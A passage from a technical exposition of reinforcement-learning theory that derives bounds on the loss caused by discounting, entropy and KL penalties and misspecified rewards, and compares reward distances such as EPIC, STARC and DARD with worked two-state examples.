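Now average both sides over the occupancy measure of $\pi^\star$, the policy with the best average return. By the balance equations, the average of $V_\gamma$ over next states equals its average over current states. The right side becomes $(1-\gamma)$ times the average of $V_\gamma$ over the states that $\pi^\star$ visits. The discounted agent's policy $\hat\pi$ always takes a maximising action, so for $\hat\pi$ the same calculation gives an equality. Subtracting one from the other,

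$$\text{loss}\;\le\;(1-\gamma)\sum_s\big[\mu_{\pi^\star}(s)-\mu_{\hat\pi}(s)\big]V_\gamma(s)\;\le\;(1-\gamma)\operatorname{span}(V_\gamma),$$

where $\mu_\pi(s)$ is the share of time that policy $\pi$ spends in state $s$.

Suppose the agent in the two-state example starts in B and has $\gamma=0.7$. Staying in B gives a discounted total of $0.8/0.3\approx2.67$. Switching to A gives nothing on the first step and 1.0 from then on, for a total of $0.7/0.3\approx2.33$. The agent therefore stays in B and loses 0.2 per step. The optimal value in A is $1/0.3\approx3.33$, so the span of $V_\gamma$ is 0.67, and 0.3 times the span gives a bound of 0.2, equal to the loss.

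Discounting changes how the agent adds up rewards, but it is equivalent to perturbing the reward. If we add $\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)V_\gamma(s')-V_\gamma(s)$ to $r(s,a)$, the new reward is never positive, and it is zero at every step under the discounted agent's policy $\hat\pi$. So $\hat\pi$ maximises average return under the perturbed reward. The added term is a shaping term with the wrong discount factor.

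### A bound that does not depend on the discounted values

The bound above is awkward for choosing $\gamma$, because $V_\gamma$ itself changes with $\gamma$. The relative value function $h$ doesn't. To bring it in, suppose the agent follows $\pi^\star$ during a run that ends with probability $1-\gamma$ after each step, as in Murphy's interpretation of discounting. If the run lasts $T$ steps, the expected total reward is at least $T\rho^\star-\operatorname{span}(h)$, by the formula for finite runs. The average length is $1/(1-\gamma)$, so from every state

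$$V_\gamma(s)\;\ge\;\frac{\rho^\star}{1-\gamma}-\operatorname{span}(h).$$

*Span-Based Optimal Sample Complexity for Average Reward MDPs* quotes a two-sided version of this inequality from earlier work. The average return of $\hat\pi$ is $(1-\gamma)$ times an average of $V_\gamma$, so it is at least $\rho^\star-(1-\gamma)\operatorname{span}(h)$. Therefore

$$\text{loss}\;\le\;(1-\gamma)\operatorname{span}(h).$$

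The example has $\operatorname{span}(h)=1$. For an agent that starts in B, the two bounds compare as follows:

| $\gamma$ | Agent in B | $(1-\gamma)\operatorname{span}(V_\gamma)$ | $(1-\gamma)\operatorname{span}(h)$ | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | stays | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 0.7 | stays | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 0.8 | stays or switches | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 or 0 |
| 0.9 | switches | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
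| 0.99 | switches | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 |

At $\gamma=0.8$ the two actions tie in B, and an agent that stays there loses exactly the amount given by the second bound. The same happens at any $\gamma$ if the reward for staying in B is $\gamma$ instead of 0.8. The agent can then lose $1-\gamma$ per step, so no smaller multiple of $(1-\gamma)\operatorname{span}(h)$ is a valid bound.

The loss disappears when the discount factor is above 0.8. Every finite MDP has such a threshold. Zurek and Chen recall the classical result that some policy is optimal for all discount factors close enough to 1, and such a policy also has the best average return. But the threshold can be extremely close to 1. For example, it is 0.999 if staying in B gives a reward of 0.999 per step. An agent with a lower discount factor then makes the wrong choice, but loses only 0.001 per step.

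The bound in terms of $h$ requires the best average return to be the same from every starting state. The bound in terms of $V_\gamma$ holds without this condition, but then it may not shrink as $\gamma$ approaches 1. For the two locked rooms that pay 0.6 and 0.5 forever, this bound stays at 0.1, although a patient agent chooses the room that pays 0.6 and loses nothing.

If the reward is also wrong, the bounds on the two losses add. The discounted agent's shortfall under $\hat r$ is at most $(1-\gamma)\operatorname{span}(\hat h)$, where $\hat h$ is the optimal relative value function for $\hat r$. This shortfall replaces $\eta$ in the earlier decomposition, so the loss is at most $(1-\gamma)\operatorname{span}(\hat h)+\operatorname{span}(\delta)$.

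### How theorists choose the discount factor

Wang, Wang and Yang (2022), in *Near Sample-Optimal Reduction-based Policy Learning for Average Reward MDP*, prove a bound of the same form with larger constants. Suppose a policy's discounted return is within $e$ of optimal from every state. Their theorem states that

$$\text{loss}\;\le\;8(1-\gamma)\operatorname{span}(h)+3(1-\gamma)\,e.$$

Their proof compares the average return with the discounted return per step twice, once for $\pi^\star$ and once for $\hat\pi$. With an exact discounted optimum, each comparison costs up to $4(1-\gamma)\operatorname{span}(h)$. The argument through random run lengths needs only one comparison and gives $(1-\gamma)[\operatorname{span}(h)+e]$. (Their proof also says that every policy's average return is the same from every starting state if the states are sufficiently connected. The policy "stay, stay" is a counterexample,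 but the conclusion survives, because each average return still lies between the smallest and largest values of $(1-\gamma)V_\gamma^\pi$.)

The theorem turns an average-return problem into a discounted one. Suppose the designers can accept a loss of $\beta$ per step. Wang, Wang and Yang set

$$1-\gamma=\frac{\beta}{12\operatorname{span}(h)}$$

and solve the discounted problem to within $e=\operatorname{span}(h)$. The two terms then add up to $\tfrac{11}{12}\beta$. For a span of 1 and $\beta=0.01$, the discounted agent has an expected lifetime of 1,200 steps. With the smaller constants, 200 steps would be enough.

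An approximate solution to the discounted problem is enough, because when $\operatorname{span}(h)$ is 1, an error of $\operatorname{span}(h)$ in a total over 1,200 steps is less than a thousandth per step.

A discount factor closer to 1 would reduce the loss further, but it makes the discounted problem harder to learn from samples. In the worst case, the number of samples needed per state-action pair grows like $1/[(1-\gamma)^3e^2]$, which is proportional to $\operatorname{span}(h)/\beta^3$ with the choices above. *Span-Based Optimal Sample Complexity for Average Reward MDPs* proves that $\operatorname{span}(h)/\beta^2$ is enough for the same $\gamma$ and target accuracy. For a span of 10 and $\beta=0.01$, this reduces the number of samples per state-action pair from ten million to 100,000, before constants and logarithmic factors.

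The saving comes from a better estimate of how much the discounted return varies from run to run. In general its variance can be of order $1/(1-\gamma)^2$. When the span is small, the values of any two states differ by at most about the span, so a bad stretch can lower the expected return from the rest of the run only by about that much. If we cut a lifetime into blocks of $\operatorname{span}(h)$ steps, there are about $1/[(1-\gamma)\operatorname{span}(h)]$ blocks. Each contributes a variance of about $\operatorname{span}(h)^2$, so the total is about $\operatorname{span}(h)/(1-\gamma)$.

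Wang, Blanchet and Glynn choose $1-\gamma$ in proportion to $\beta$ divided by the mixing time. The mixing time is the number of steps the starting state's influence takes to fade under the slowest policy. They trace approximating average return by discounted return to a 1975 paper by Hordijk and Tijms. Any rule based on mixing time fails in the two-state example because the alternating policy makes the mixing time infinite, although the span is only 1.

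Designers may not know the span, and Zurek and Chen report that no method can estimate it to within a constant factor from a reasonable number of samples in every MDP. One of their alternatives sets the expected lifetime to $\sqrt n$ steps, where $n$ is the number of samples per pair. Discounting then lowers the average return by at most $\operatorname{span}(h)/\sqrt n$, which shrinks at the same rate as the usual sampling error. The guarantee requires about $[\operatorname{span}(h)^2+1]/\beta^2$ samples per pair, which for a span of 10 is roughly ten times as many as when the span is known.

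### An entropy bonus

The entropy of the agent's choice in state $s$ is $-\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\log\pi(a\mid s)$. It is zero if the agent always picks the same action, and reaches its maximum, $\log|\mathcal A|$, if all $|\mathcal A|$ actions are equally likely. An agent with an entropy bonus of weight $\tau$ maximises

$$\rho_r(\pi)+\tau\,\mathcal E(\pi),$$

where $\mathcal E(\pi)$ is the average entropy over the states that $\pi$ visits.

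The trained policy scores at least as high as $\pi^\star$ on this objective. Rearranging that inequality gives

$$\text{loss}\;\le\;\tau\big[\mathcal E(\hat\pi)-\mathcal E(\pi^\star)\big]\;\le\;\tau\log|\mathcal A|.$$

The proof doesn't use $\gamma$, the span or how the states connect. With two actions and $\tau=0.1$, the bound is 0.069 per step.

In the two-state example, the actual loss at $\tau=0.1$ is less than $10^{-8}$. A detour from A to B and back forfeits two rewards of 1.0, so the agent hardly ever takes it to gain entropy. At $\tau=1$, the bonus is comparable to the rewards, so the agent leaves A on 22% of its visits and loses 0.33 per step, where the bound is 0.69.

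The bound is closest to the actual loss when many actions are slightly worse than the best one. Suppose an agent has a single state and 1,000 actions, and 999 of them are worse than the best by $5.4\tau$. The best action is about 220 times as likely as any other single action, but the agent still picks one of the others about 82% of the time. The loss is $4.4\tau$, and the bound is $6.9\tau$. With suitable rewards, the ratio of loss to bound approaches 1 as the number of actions grows.

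By the same comparison, the total loss in discounted return is at most $\tau\log|\mathcal A|/(1-\gamma)$, which is again $\tau\log|\mathcal A|$ per step. If we replace entropy with any other function of the action probabilities that ranges between $L$ and $U$, the loss is at most $\tau(U-L)$ per step, or $\tau(U-L)/(1-\gamma)$ in discounted total.

Geist, Scherrer and Pietquin (2019), in *A Theory of Regularized Markov Decision Processes*, develop a general theory of such regularisers and analyse how errors propagate through algorithms that use them. They build it on the Legendre–Fenchel transform, a standard tool of convex optimisation. Here the transform takes the values of the actions in a state and returns the best achievable sum of expected value and bonus. For the entropy bonus, this is a smoothed maximum,

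$$\tau\log\sum_a e^{Q(a)/\tau},$$

which exceeds the true maximum by at most $\tau\log|\mathcal A|$.

### A KL penalty

Let $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ be the reference policy. The KL divergence of the agent's choice in state $s$ from the reference is

$$\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)}.$$

Write $K(\pi)$ for its average over the states that $\pi$ visits. An agent with a penalty of weight $\tau$ maximises $\rho_r(\pi)-\tau K(\pi)$. Comparing $\hat\pi$ with $\pi^\star$ as before gives

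$$\text{loss}\;\le\;\tau\big[K(\pi^\star)-K(\hat\pi)\big]\;\le\;\tau K(\pi^\star).$$

If $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ picks all actions with equal probability, the divergence is $\log|\mathcal A|$ minus the entropy, so the penalty has the same effect as an entropy bonus.

When $\pi^\star$ always picks the same action in a given state, $K(\pi^\star)$ is the average of $\log(1/p)$, where $p$ is the reference's probability of that action. Suppose the reference in the two-state example stays in A with probability 0.9. The best policy stays in A, so $K(\pi^\star)=\log(1/0.9)\approx0.105$, and with $\tau=0.1$ the loss is at most 0.011.

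If the reference instead stays in A only 1% of the time and stays in B 99% of the time, then $K(\pi^\star)=\log100\approx4.6$ and the bound is 0.46. After the penalty, staying in A scores only $1.0-0.46=0.54$ per step, while staying in B scores almost 0.8. The agent therefore settles in B even though its reward is correct, and the actual loss is 0.2.

If the reference policy never takes the best action, the divergence is infinite and the bound gives no information. The agent then cannot choose that action under any positive penalty weight. But a large divergence in a state that $\pi^\star$ visits only once adds nothing to $K(\pi^\star)$.

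*A unified view of entropy-regularized Markov decision processes* (2017) gives the undiscounted problem a Bellman equation that subtracts the log ratio of the two policies' action probabilities from the reward at each step. Value iteration, which repeatedly updates estimated values, can then find the penalised policy.

### When the reward is wrong as well

So far a penalty has only cost the agent reward. It can also make the agent less sensitive to errors in the reward. This is easiest to show in a one-step problem, where the agent picks one action $a$ and receives $r(a)$. The penalised return is

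$$J_r(\pi)=\sum_a\pi(a)\,r(a)-\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification*, recall that the best penalised policy and its score are

$$\pi_r(a)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\,e^{r(a)/\tau}}{\sum_{a'}\pi_{\text{ref}}(a')\,e^{r(a')/\tau}},\qquad F(r)=\tau\log\sum_a\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\,e^{r(a)/\tau}.$$

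The policy, called a Gibbs policy, changes gradually with the reward. $F$ is the smooth counterpart of the best unpenalised return, which is not differentiable at some rewards.

Let the agent optimise $\hat r=r+\delta$, and define $g(t)=F(\hat r-t\delta)$, which moves from the perturbed reward at $t=0$ to the true one at $t=1$. The slope of $F$ in any direction is the policy's average of that direction, so $g'(0)$ is minus the average of $\delta$ under the trained policy. The agent's shortfall in penalised return is therefore

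$$J_r(\pi_r)-J_r(\pi_{\hat r})=g(1)-g(0)-g'(0).$$

By Taylor's theorem this equals $\tfrac12g''(t)$ for some $t$ between 0 and 1. The second derivative is $1/\tau$ times the variance of $\delta$ under the Gibbs policy at that point, and the variance of a quantity with a given span is at most a quarter of the span squared. Hence

$$J_r(\pi_r)-J_r(\pi_{\hat r})\;\le\;\frac{\operatorname{span}(\delta)^2}{8\tau}.$$

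With an error span of 0.2 and $\tau=0.1$, the bound on the loss with the penalty is 0.05. Without a penalty, the loss can reach the full span, 0.2. Halving the error halves the unpenalised bound but quarters the penalised one. The penalised bound is smaller only while the span is below $8\tau$, which is 0.8 here.

Unlike the others, this bound subtracts the penalty from the agent's true reward and compares the agent with the best penalised policy, which may itself fall well short of $\pi^\star$. Suppose two actions have true rewards of 1.0 and 0.8, $\hat r$ gives 1.0 to both, and the reference policy picks each half of the time. An unpenalised agent may choose the worse action and lose 0.2. With $\tau=0.1$, the trained policy matches the reference. Its shortfall in penalised return is 0.043, within the bound of 0.05, but it loses 0.1 in true reward.

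To return to the original yardstick, we have to add the cost of the penalty:

$$\text{loss}\;\le\;\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^\star\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})+\frac{\operatorname{span}(\delta)^2}{8\tau}.$$

In the example, the right side is $0.069+0.05=0.119$. A smaller $\tau$ reduces the first term and increases the second. At the best $\tau$, the right side equals $\operatorname{span}(\delta)\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi^\star\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})/2}$, which is again proportional to the error. This is smaller than the unpenalised bound only if the KL divergence is below 2. If there is a single best action, that means the reference policy must pick it at least 14% of the time.

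### Longer problems and learning from data

In an episode of $H$ steps with correct transitions, the same argument bounds the shortfall in total penalised return by $H^2\operatorname{span}(\delta)^2/(8\tau)$. The second derivative now adds up the variance that the agent's own random choices contribute to the total of $\delta$ over the episode. This can't exceed the variance of the total, which is at most $H^2\operatorname{span}(\delta)^2/4$. Per step, the bound is

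$$\frac{H\operatorname{span}(\delta)^2}{8\tau}.$$

The second-order bound grows with $H$, so it is useful only for short episodes or small errors. With $\tau=0.1$ and a span of 0.02, it is 0.005 per step for ten-step episodes, compared with a bound of 0.02 without a penalty. For episodes longer than 40 steps, the second-order bound is the weaker of the two.

Hong and colleagues study an agent that must learn the reward while it acts, using a set of models too simple to include the true one. The best model in the set has error $\zeta$ at the state-action pair where it is least accurate, and even unlimited data cannot remove this error.

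Their algorithm for one-step problems fits a model to past rewards, adds a bonus for uncertainty plus $\zeta$ itself, and then samples an action from the resulting Gibbs policy. They measure regret, the agent's total shortfall in penalised return over $T$ rounds. With high probability it is at most of order

$$\frac1\tau\Big[d\,\log(NT/\alpha)+T\zeta^2\Big],$$

where $N$ is the number of models, $\alpha$ is the allowed failure probability and $d$ measures how complex the set of models is. When $d$ grows slowly with $T$, the first term becomes negligible per round, leaving a shortfall of order $\zeta^2/\tau$. This agrees with the direct argument, since an error of at most $\zeta$ everywhere has a span of at most $2\zeta$, and the second-order bound is then $\zeta^2/(2\tau)$.

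For episodes of $H$ steps, the corresponding term is $H^3T\zeta^2/\tau$, or $H^2\zeta^2/\tau$ per step, where $\zeta$ is the error in fitting the reward plus the estimated value of the next state. With $\zeta=0.01$ and $\tau=0.1$, the per-step term is 0.1 for $H=10$ and 10 for $H=100$, before constants and logarithmic factors. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so a value of 10 is uninformative. Hong and colleagues leave open whether a smaller power of $H$ is possible. The direct argument gives a factor of $H^2$ per episode, but it applies to known transitions and exact planning, so it doesn't settle the question.

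Their algorithm needs to know $\zeta$ in advance, although they describe a standard way to try several values when it is unknown. The theorem also requires the best model to be accurate at every state-action pair. Hong and colleagues warn that a KL penalty alone can fail when reward errors are occasionally very large.

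## Can a distance between reward functions bound the loss?

The uniform error compares two rewards entry by entry, so it also counts differences that don't affect behaviour. If $\hat r$ is the true reward of the two-state example multiplied by 100, the uniform error is 99 and the loss is zero. Shaping can also make the error arbitrarily large without causing any loss. Conversely, a tiny error can reverse every preference. This happens if the true reward is 0.001 for staying in A, 0.0008 for staying in B and 0 for switching, and $\hat r=-r$. The two rewards never differ by more than 0.002, yet the trained agent alternates between the states, which is the worst it could do. Its loss of 0.001 per step satisfies the $2\varepsilon$ bound but equals the entire optimal average return.

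It therefore makes sense to compare the loss with the range of return, which is the best return any policy can achieve under the true reward minus the worst. If a distance ignored harmless differences and tracked this relative loss, designers could use it to check whether a learned reward is good enough before they train an agent on it.

Designers usually judge a learned reward by training an agent on it and watching what the agent does. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, point out that this takes a lot of computation and can mislead. A bad result may come from the training rather than the reward, and a reward that gives a good result may still fail when the environment changes. For example, if a user prefers place 1 to place 2 and place 2 to place 3, but the learned reward swaps the last two, the agent still goes to place 1. If place 1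 later becomes unreachable, the agent goes to place 3, which the user likes least.

### When two rewards rank all policies alike

A distance should be zero when the two rewards agree about every pair of policies. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that, for discounted returns, two rewards rank all policies in the same order if and only if we can turn one into the other by a combination of

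- potential-based shaping with the agent's own discount factor,
- multiplication by a positive number, and
- redistribution over next states, which moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing its expected value.

Adding a constant counts as shaping here, because with discounting a constant potential adds the same amount to every reward. If an action leads to one of two states with equal probability, redistribution treats rewards of 1 for the first and 0 for the second as equivalent to 0.5 for both. Redistribution can also change the reward for impossible transitions in any way. It has no effect on rewards of the form $r(s,a)$, which already average over next states.

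The geometry of occupancy measures rules out other cases. Each reward defines a linear function on the solid of occupancy measures. If two such functions put all points in the same order, one is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. So for some positive $\lambda$, the reward $F=\hat r-\lambda r$ gives every policy the same return. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) proves that adding $F$ to any reward leaves the order of policies unchanged exactly when $F$ gives every policy the same return. By the same argument as for average return, $F$ must then be shaping, and its potential is minus its discounted value function.

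Two rewards can share a best policy without ranking all policies alike. In the two-state example, raising the reward for staying in B from 0.8 to 0.95 causes an optimal agent no loss. But an agent that spends 90% of its time staying in A and the rest switching back and forth has an average return of 0.9 under both rewards. An agent that stays in B averages 0.8 under the true reward and 0.95 under the perturbed one, so the two rewards rank these agents in opposite orders.

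### EPIC

Gleave and colleagues call their distance EPIC, for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison. It applies to rewards $R(s,a,s')$ that may depend on the next state. It begins by converting each reward to a canonical form that is the same for all shaped versions of it:

$$C(R)(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\mathbb E\big[\gamma R(s',U,Y)-R(s,U,Y)-\gamma R(X,U,Y)\big].$$

Here $X$ and $Y$ are random states and $U$ is a random action, drawn independently from distributions the user chooses. If we shape $R$ with a potential $\Phi$, the reward for leaving $s$ falls by $\Phi(s)$. The typical reward for leaving $s$ falls by the same amount, and the formula subtracts it, so $\Phi(s)$ cancels. The terms for $s'$ cancel in the same way, and the last term removes constants.

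EPIC then normalises the two canonical rewards and compares them by computing their Pearson correlation over a chosen distribution of transitions, called the coverage distribution. The correlation ignores scale, so multiplying a reward by a positive number has no effect. The distance is

$$D_{\text{EPIC}}(R,\hat R)=\sqrt{\frac{1-\text{correlation}}{2}},$$

which is 0 for perfectly correlated rewards, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposites. Mathematicians call it a pseudometric, because it obeys the usual rules for a distance except that two different rewards can be at distance zero.

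The regret bound, with the constants exactly as Gleave and colleagues give them, is

$$G_R(\pi_R^\star)-G_R(\pi_{\hat R}^\star)\;\le\;16K\,\|R\|_2\,(1-\gamma)^{-1}D_{\text{EPIC}}(R,\hat R).$$

The left side is the loss in discounted return $G_R$ from following an optimal policy for $\hat R$ instead of one for $R$. The number $K$ must be large enough that, at every time step, each transition's probability under either policy is at most $K$ times its probability under the coverage distribution. If that distribution is uniform, $K$ can be the number of states squared times the number of actions.

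In the two-state example, suppose $\hat r$ gives 1.1 for staying in B, $\gamma=0.99$, all the distributions are uniform, and each action has the same reward wherever it leads. The EPIC distance is then 0.11, and $K$ is 8. Even if we calculate the norm by averaging the squared rewards instead of summing them, the bound is about 9 per step, though no policy in this problem can lose more than 1. The correlation would have to exceed 0.9997 to bring the bound below 1. Gleave and colleagues still found in experiments that EPIC distance predicted how well training turned out.

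### STARC

*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023), short for standardised reward comparison, defines a family of distances that also take the environment's transitions into account. The method puts each reward into a canonical form, divides it by a norm (a measure of its size), and measures the distance between the results.

One way to get a canonical form is value-adjusted levelling. Choose any policy $\pi$, calculate its discounted value $V^\pi$ under the reward in question, and set

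$$c(r)(s,a)=r(s,a)-V^\pi(s)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V^\pi(s').$$

This is shaping with $V^\pi$ as the potential. If $r$ already includes shaping by $\Phi$, $V^\pi$ is lower by exactly $\Phi$, and the two changes cancel. Using the expected reward over next states also removes redistribution.

This example uses the same perturbation, a reward of 1.1 for staying in B, with $\gamma=0.99$. The policy $\pi$ chooses at random between staying and switching, as in the experiments by Skalse and colleagues. Under the true reward, $V^\pi$ is 45.05 in A and 44.95 in B. Under the perturbed reward, it is 52.475 in A and 52.525 in B.

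| Action | $r$ | $c(r)$ | $c(r)$ / norm | $\hat r$ | $c(\hat r)$ | $c(\hat r)$ / norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in A | 1.0 | 0.550 | 0.596 | 1.0 | 0.475 | 0.451 |
| Switch from A to B | 0 | −0.550 | −0.596 | 0 | −0.475 | −0.451 |
| Stay in B | 0.8 | 0.351 | 0.380 | 1.1 | 0.575 | 0.545 |
| Switch from B to A | 0 | −0.351 | −0.380 | 0 | −0.575 | −0.545 |

The Euclidean norm is 0.92 for $c(r)$ and 1.05 for $c(\hat r)$. The Euclidean distance between the two normalised columns is 0.31, compared with 2 for opposite rewards.

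Skalse and colleagues prove that every STARC distance $d$ bounds regret from above and below. Let $J_r(\pi)$ be the discounted return of $\pi$ under $r$. The upper bound holds for any two policies for which $\hat r$ ranks $\pi_2$ at least as high as $\pi_1$:

$$J_r(\pi_1)-J_r(\pi_2)\;\le\;U\,\big[\max_\pi J_r(\pi)-\min_\pi J_r(\pi)\big]\,d(r,\hat r).$$

The upper bound covers the loss of an exactly trained agent, with $\pi_1$ optimal under $r$ and $\pi_2$ optimal under $\hat r$, and of an agent that starts from some other policy and improves on it according to $\hat r$. By the lower bound, for any two rewards there is some pair of policies that $\hat r$ ranks in this way and for which the left side is at least $L$ times the range times the distance. The positive constants $U$ and $L$ depend on the environment and the chosen distance, but not on the rewards.

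Without a lower bound, a distance could be large for two rewards that are practically interchangeable, and designers would reject good rewards. If both bounds hold, the distance is small exactly when the worst-case regret is a small share of the range. Any two distances with both bounds therefore agree up to constant factors, and Skalse and colleagues conclude that no other distance is likely to be much better.

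An optimal agent may lose nothing even when the distance is large, because the lower bound applies to some pair of policies, which may not include an optimal one. With the reward of 0.95 for staying in B, the distance is positive but the loss is zero. There is regret if an agent starts by staying in A 90% of the time and training then moves it to B.

The constant factors can also be large. Value-adjusted levelling works with any policy, but different policies give very different distances for the same two rewards. For the example, the table shows three choices, along with the bound on the loss per step that we get by following the proof for Euclidean distance:

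| Policy used for levelling | Distance between $r$ and $\hat r$ | Bound on loss per step |
|---|---|---|
| always switch | 0.16 | 0.40 |
| choose at random | 0.31 | 0.57 |
| always stay | 1.99 | 112 |

An agent that starts in A loses 0.21 per step in discounted return. All three distances satisfy the theorems, but the rewards look almost the same under one and like opposites under another. Levelling with "always stay" compares each switch with staying put for good. Under $r$, moving from A to B for good is a mistake and moving from B to A is an improvement, while under $\hat r$ the reverse is true. The canonical rewards are also far larger under this policy, with a norm of 28 for the true reward instead of about 1. Skalse and colleagues note that the canonical form with the smallest norm gives tighter bounds. Designers therefore can't judge how much return is at stake from a STARC distance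 unless they also know its constants.

### The dispute over EPIC

Skalse and colleagues prove that EPIC gives neither an upper nor a lower bound on regret relative to the range of return. The upper bound fails because EPIC depends on the rewards for transitions that can't happen. In the two-state example, staying in A never leads to B. Suppose we change both $r$ and $-r$ to give that impossible transition a reward of one million. The shared million dominates the correlation, so the EPIC distance is close to zero, but an agent trained on the second reward does as badly as possible under the first.

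This doesn't contradict the bound of Gleave and colleagues, because the right side of their bound includes $\|R\|_2$, which the million makes very large. Skalse and colleagues extend that bound from optimal policies to all pairs of policies. They object to measuring the loss against the norm, because designers want to know what share of the achievable return they could lose.

EPIC is designed not to depend on the environment's transitions, because Gleave and colleagues want to judge a reward that an agent may later optimise in a different environment. Transitions that are impossible in training may become possible there. If staying in A could lead to B after deployment, the reward of one million would matter a lot. They also point out that no distance can bound regret from below in every environment. For example, if the next state is random whatever the agent does, regret is zero however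 different the rewards are.

That defence doesn't cover one of the examples in *STARC*. Two rewards are zero except for one action in one state, which can lead to either of two next states. One reward gives 1 for the first outcome and a small positive value for the second, and the other swaps these values. In every environment, taking that action more often increases the return under both rewards, so they always rank policies alike, even though the EPIC distance between them is positive.

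The Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD), an intermediate proposal from *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022), replaces some of EPIC's random next states with ones drawn from the environment's transitions. Like EPIC, it is unaffected by shaping. Skalse and colleagues object that no one has proved a regret bound for it and that it can still depend on impossible transitions. In their counterexample, three states follow one another in a fixed cycle whatever the agent does. Two rewards that differ only on impossible transitions are therefore equivalent, but DARD assigns them a positive distance.

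Skalse and colleagues also compared the distances on 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random MDPs with 32 states, 4 actions and $\gamma=0.95$. They measured how closely each distance correlated with the regret of optimal policies:

| Distance | Correlation with regret |
|---|---|
| EPIC | 0.778 |
| DARD | 0.782 |
| STARC with value-adjusted levelling, Euclidean norm | 0.856 |
| STARC with value-adjusted levelling, sum of absolute values | 0.873 |

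The comparison favours STARC because the environment is fixed and many transitions are impossible, but EPIC does almost as well. The choice of norm can matter more than the canonical form. With a different pair of norms, the correlation for EPIC's canonical form fell to 0.052.

STARC distances are harder to estimate in large environments. In a simulated robot-arm task, Skalse and colleagues estimated the distance between a reward and a shaped copy of itself as 0.90, although the correct value is zero. Their estimate for the reward and its negative was 1.71. The estimates put all the test rewards in the expected order but were too inaccurate to use in a regret bound. This is probably because the calculation adds up absolute values, so sampling errors accumulate instead of cancelling.

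Missing data is another problem for EPIC and DARD. Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, give the example of a ten-by-ten grid, which has at least 10,000 conceivable transitions. An agent that moves one square at a time can make fewer than 400 of them, and the data may not contain a reward for the rest. Their own distance adds more averages to the canonical form to handle these gaps. They also object that STARC's levelling requires a value function, which can take about as much computation as training a policy, which these distances were meant to avoid.

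### Rewards inferred from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from an agent's behaviour using a behavioural model, which is an assumption about how the behaviour follows from the reward. One such model is that the agent always acts optimally. Another is that it is Boltzmann-rational, meaning that it picks each action with probability proportional to $e^{\beta Q(s,a)}$, where $Q$ is the optimal action value. Humans fit neither model exactly, so the inferred reward will be perturbed.

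Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, study how large that perturbation can be using a STARC distance, halved so that it runs from 0 to 1. If the model's discount factor is wrong by any amount, no error below 0.5 can be guaranteed. This holds whenever actions affect the next state and reward shaping leaves the model's output unchanged, as it does for all the standard models. The same limit applies if the model's transition probabilities are slightly wrong. Skalse and Abate describe rewards at a distance of 0.5 as nearly orthogonal, though by their formula the angle between the standardised rewards is 60 degrees.

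The result for discounting is closely related to shaping with the wrong discount factor. A learner that assumes a factor $\gamma'$ can't distinguish a reward from any version of it shaped with $\gamma'$. If the correct factor is $\gamma$, the loss from such shaping can reach $|\gamma'-\gamma|\operatorname{span}(\Phi)$ per step. Behaviour doesn't limit the span of $\Phi$, so this loss can be large even when the two factors are almost equal.

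Small errors in the observed policy are also a problem. Skalse and Abate prove that, for any model in which the policy varies continuously with the reward, no error below 1 can be guaranteed, even if the observed policy is almost exactly right. This is because a very weak preference and its opposite both produce almost random behaviour. In the two-state example with $\gamma=0.99$ and $\beta=1$, a Boltzmann-rational agent with reward $0.001\,r$ stays in A with probability 50.05%. With the opposite reward, $-0.001\,r$, it stays with probability 49.98%. An observer would need a great deal of data to tell the two rewards apart.

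A wrong value of $\beta$, by contrast, does not change the inferred ranking of policies. Changing $\beta$ is equivalent to multiplying the reward by a positive number, which does not affect STARC distances.

These theorems concern the worst case over a very large set of rewards, so they don't show that inference usually fails. Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the set might avoid some of the problems, as long as it still contains the true reward. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) cites experiments by Chan and colleagues in which wrong behavioural models led to large errors, but more accurate models reduced them.

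### A version for average return

The bounds above assume discounting. Gleave and colleagues remark that their results can extend to undiscounted total return under conditions that make the total converge, but total return differs from average return. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with the Average Reward Criterion* (2023) studies how to infer a reward from an agent that optimises its long-run average reward, but no average-return version of EPIC or STARC appears to have been published.

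Letting $\gamma$ approach 1 doesn't necessarily turn the STARC bounds into a bound on the loss in average return. The discounted return per step tends to the average return, but the constants in the bounds can grow without limit, as they do in the example when we use the policy "always stay" for levelling.

The range bound on the loss leads to a distance that avoids this. Let $W(r)$ be the range of average return under $r$. Multiplying $\hat r$ by a positive number $\lambda$ doesn't change which policies are optimal, so the bound applies to the perturbation $\lambda\hat r-r$ as well:

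$$\text{loss}\;\le\;W(r-\lambda\hat r)\qquad\text{for every }\lambda>0.$$

If neither range is zero, rescale both rewards to have a range of 1 and define

$$d(r,\hat r)=W\!\left(\frac{r}{W(r)}-\frac{\hat r}{W(\hat r)}\right).$$

Choosing $\lambda=W(r)/W(\hat r)$ gives $\text{loss}\le W(r)\,d(r,\hat r)$, a bound of the STARC form with $U=1$. Shaping and added constants don't change any range, so they don't change this distance.

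There is also a lower bound. If the agent may toss a coin at the start to decide which policy to follow, linear programming duality implies that the worst-case regret over all pairs of policies equals the smallest value of $W(r-\lambda\hat r)$ over $\lambda\ge0$. Write $u$ and $v$ for the rescaled rewards. For any $\lambda$,

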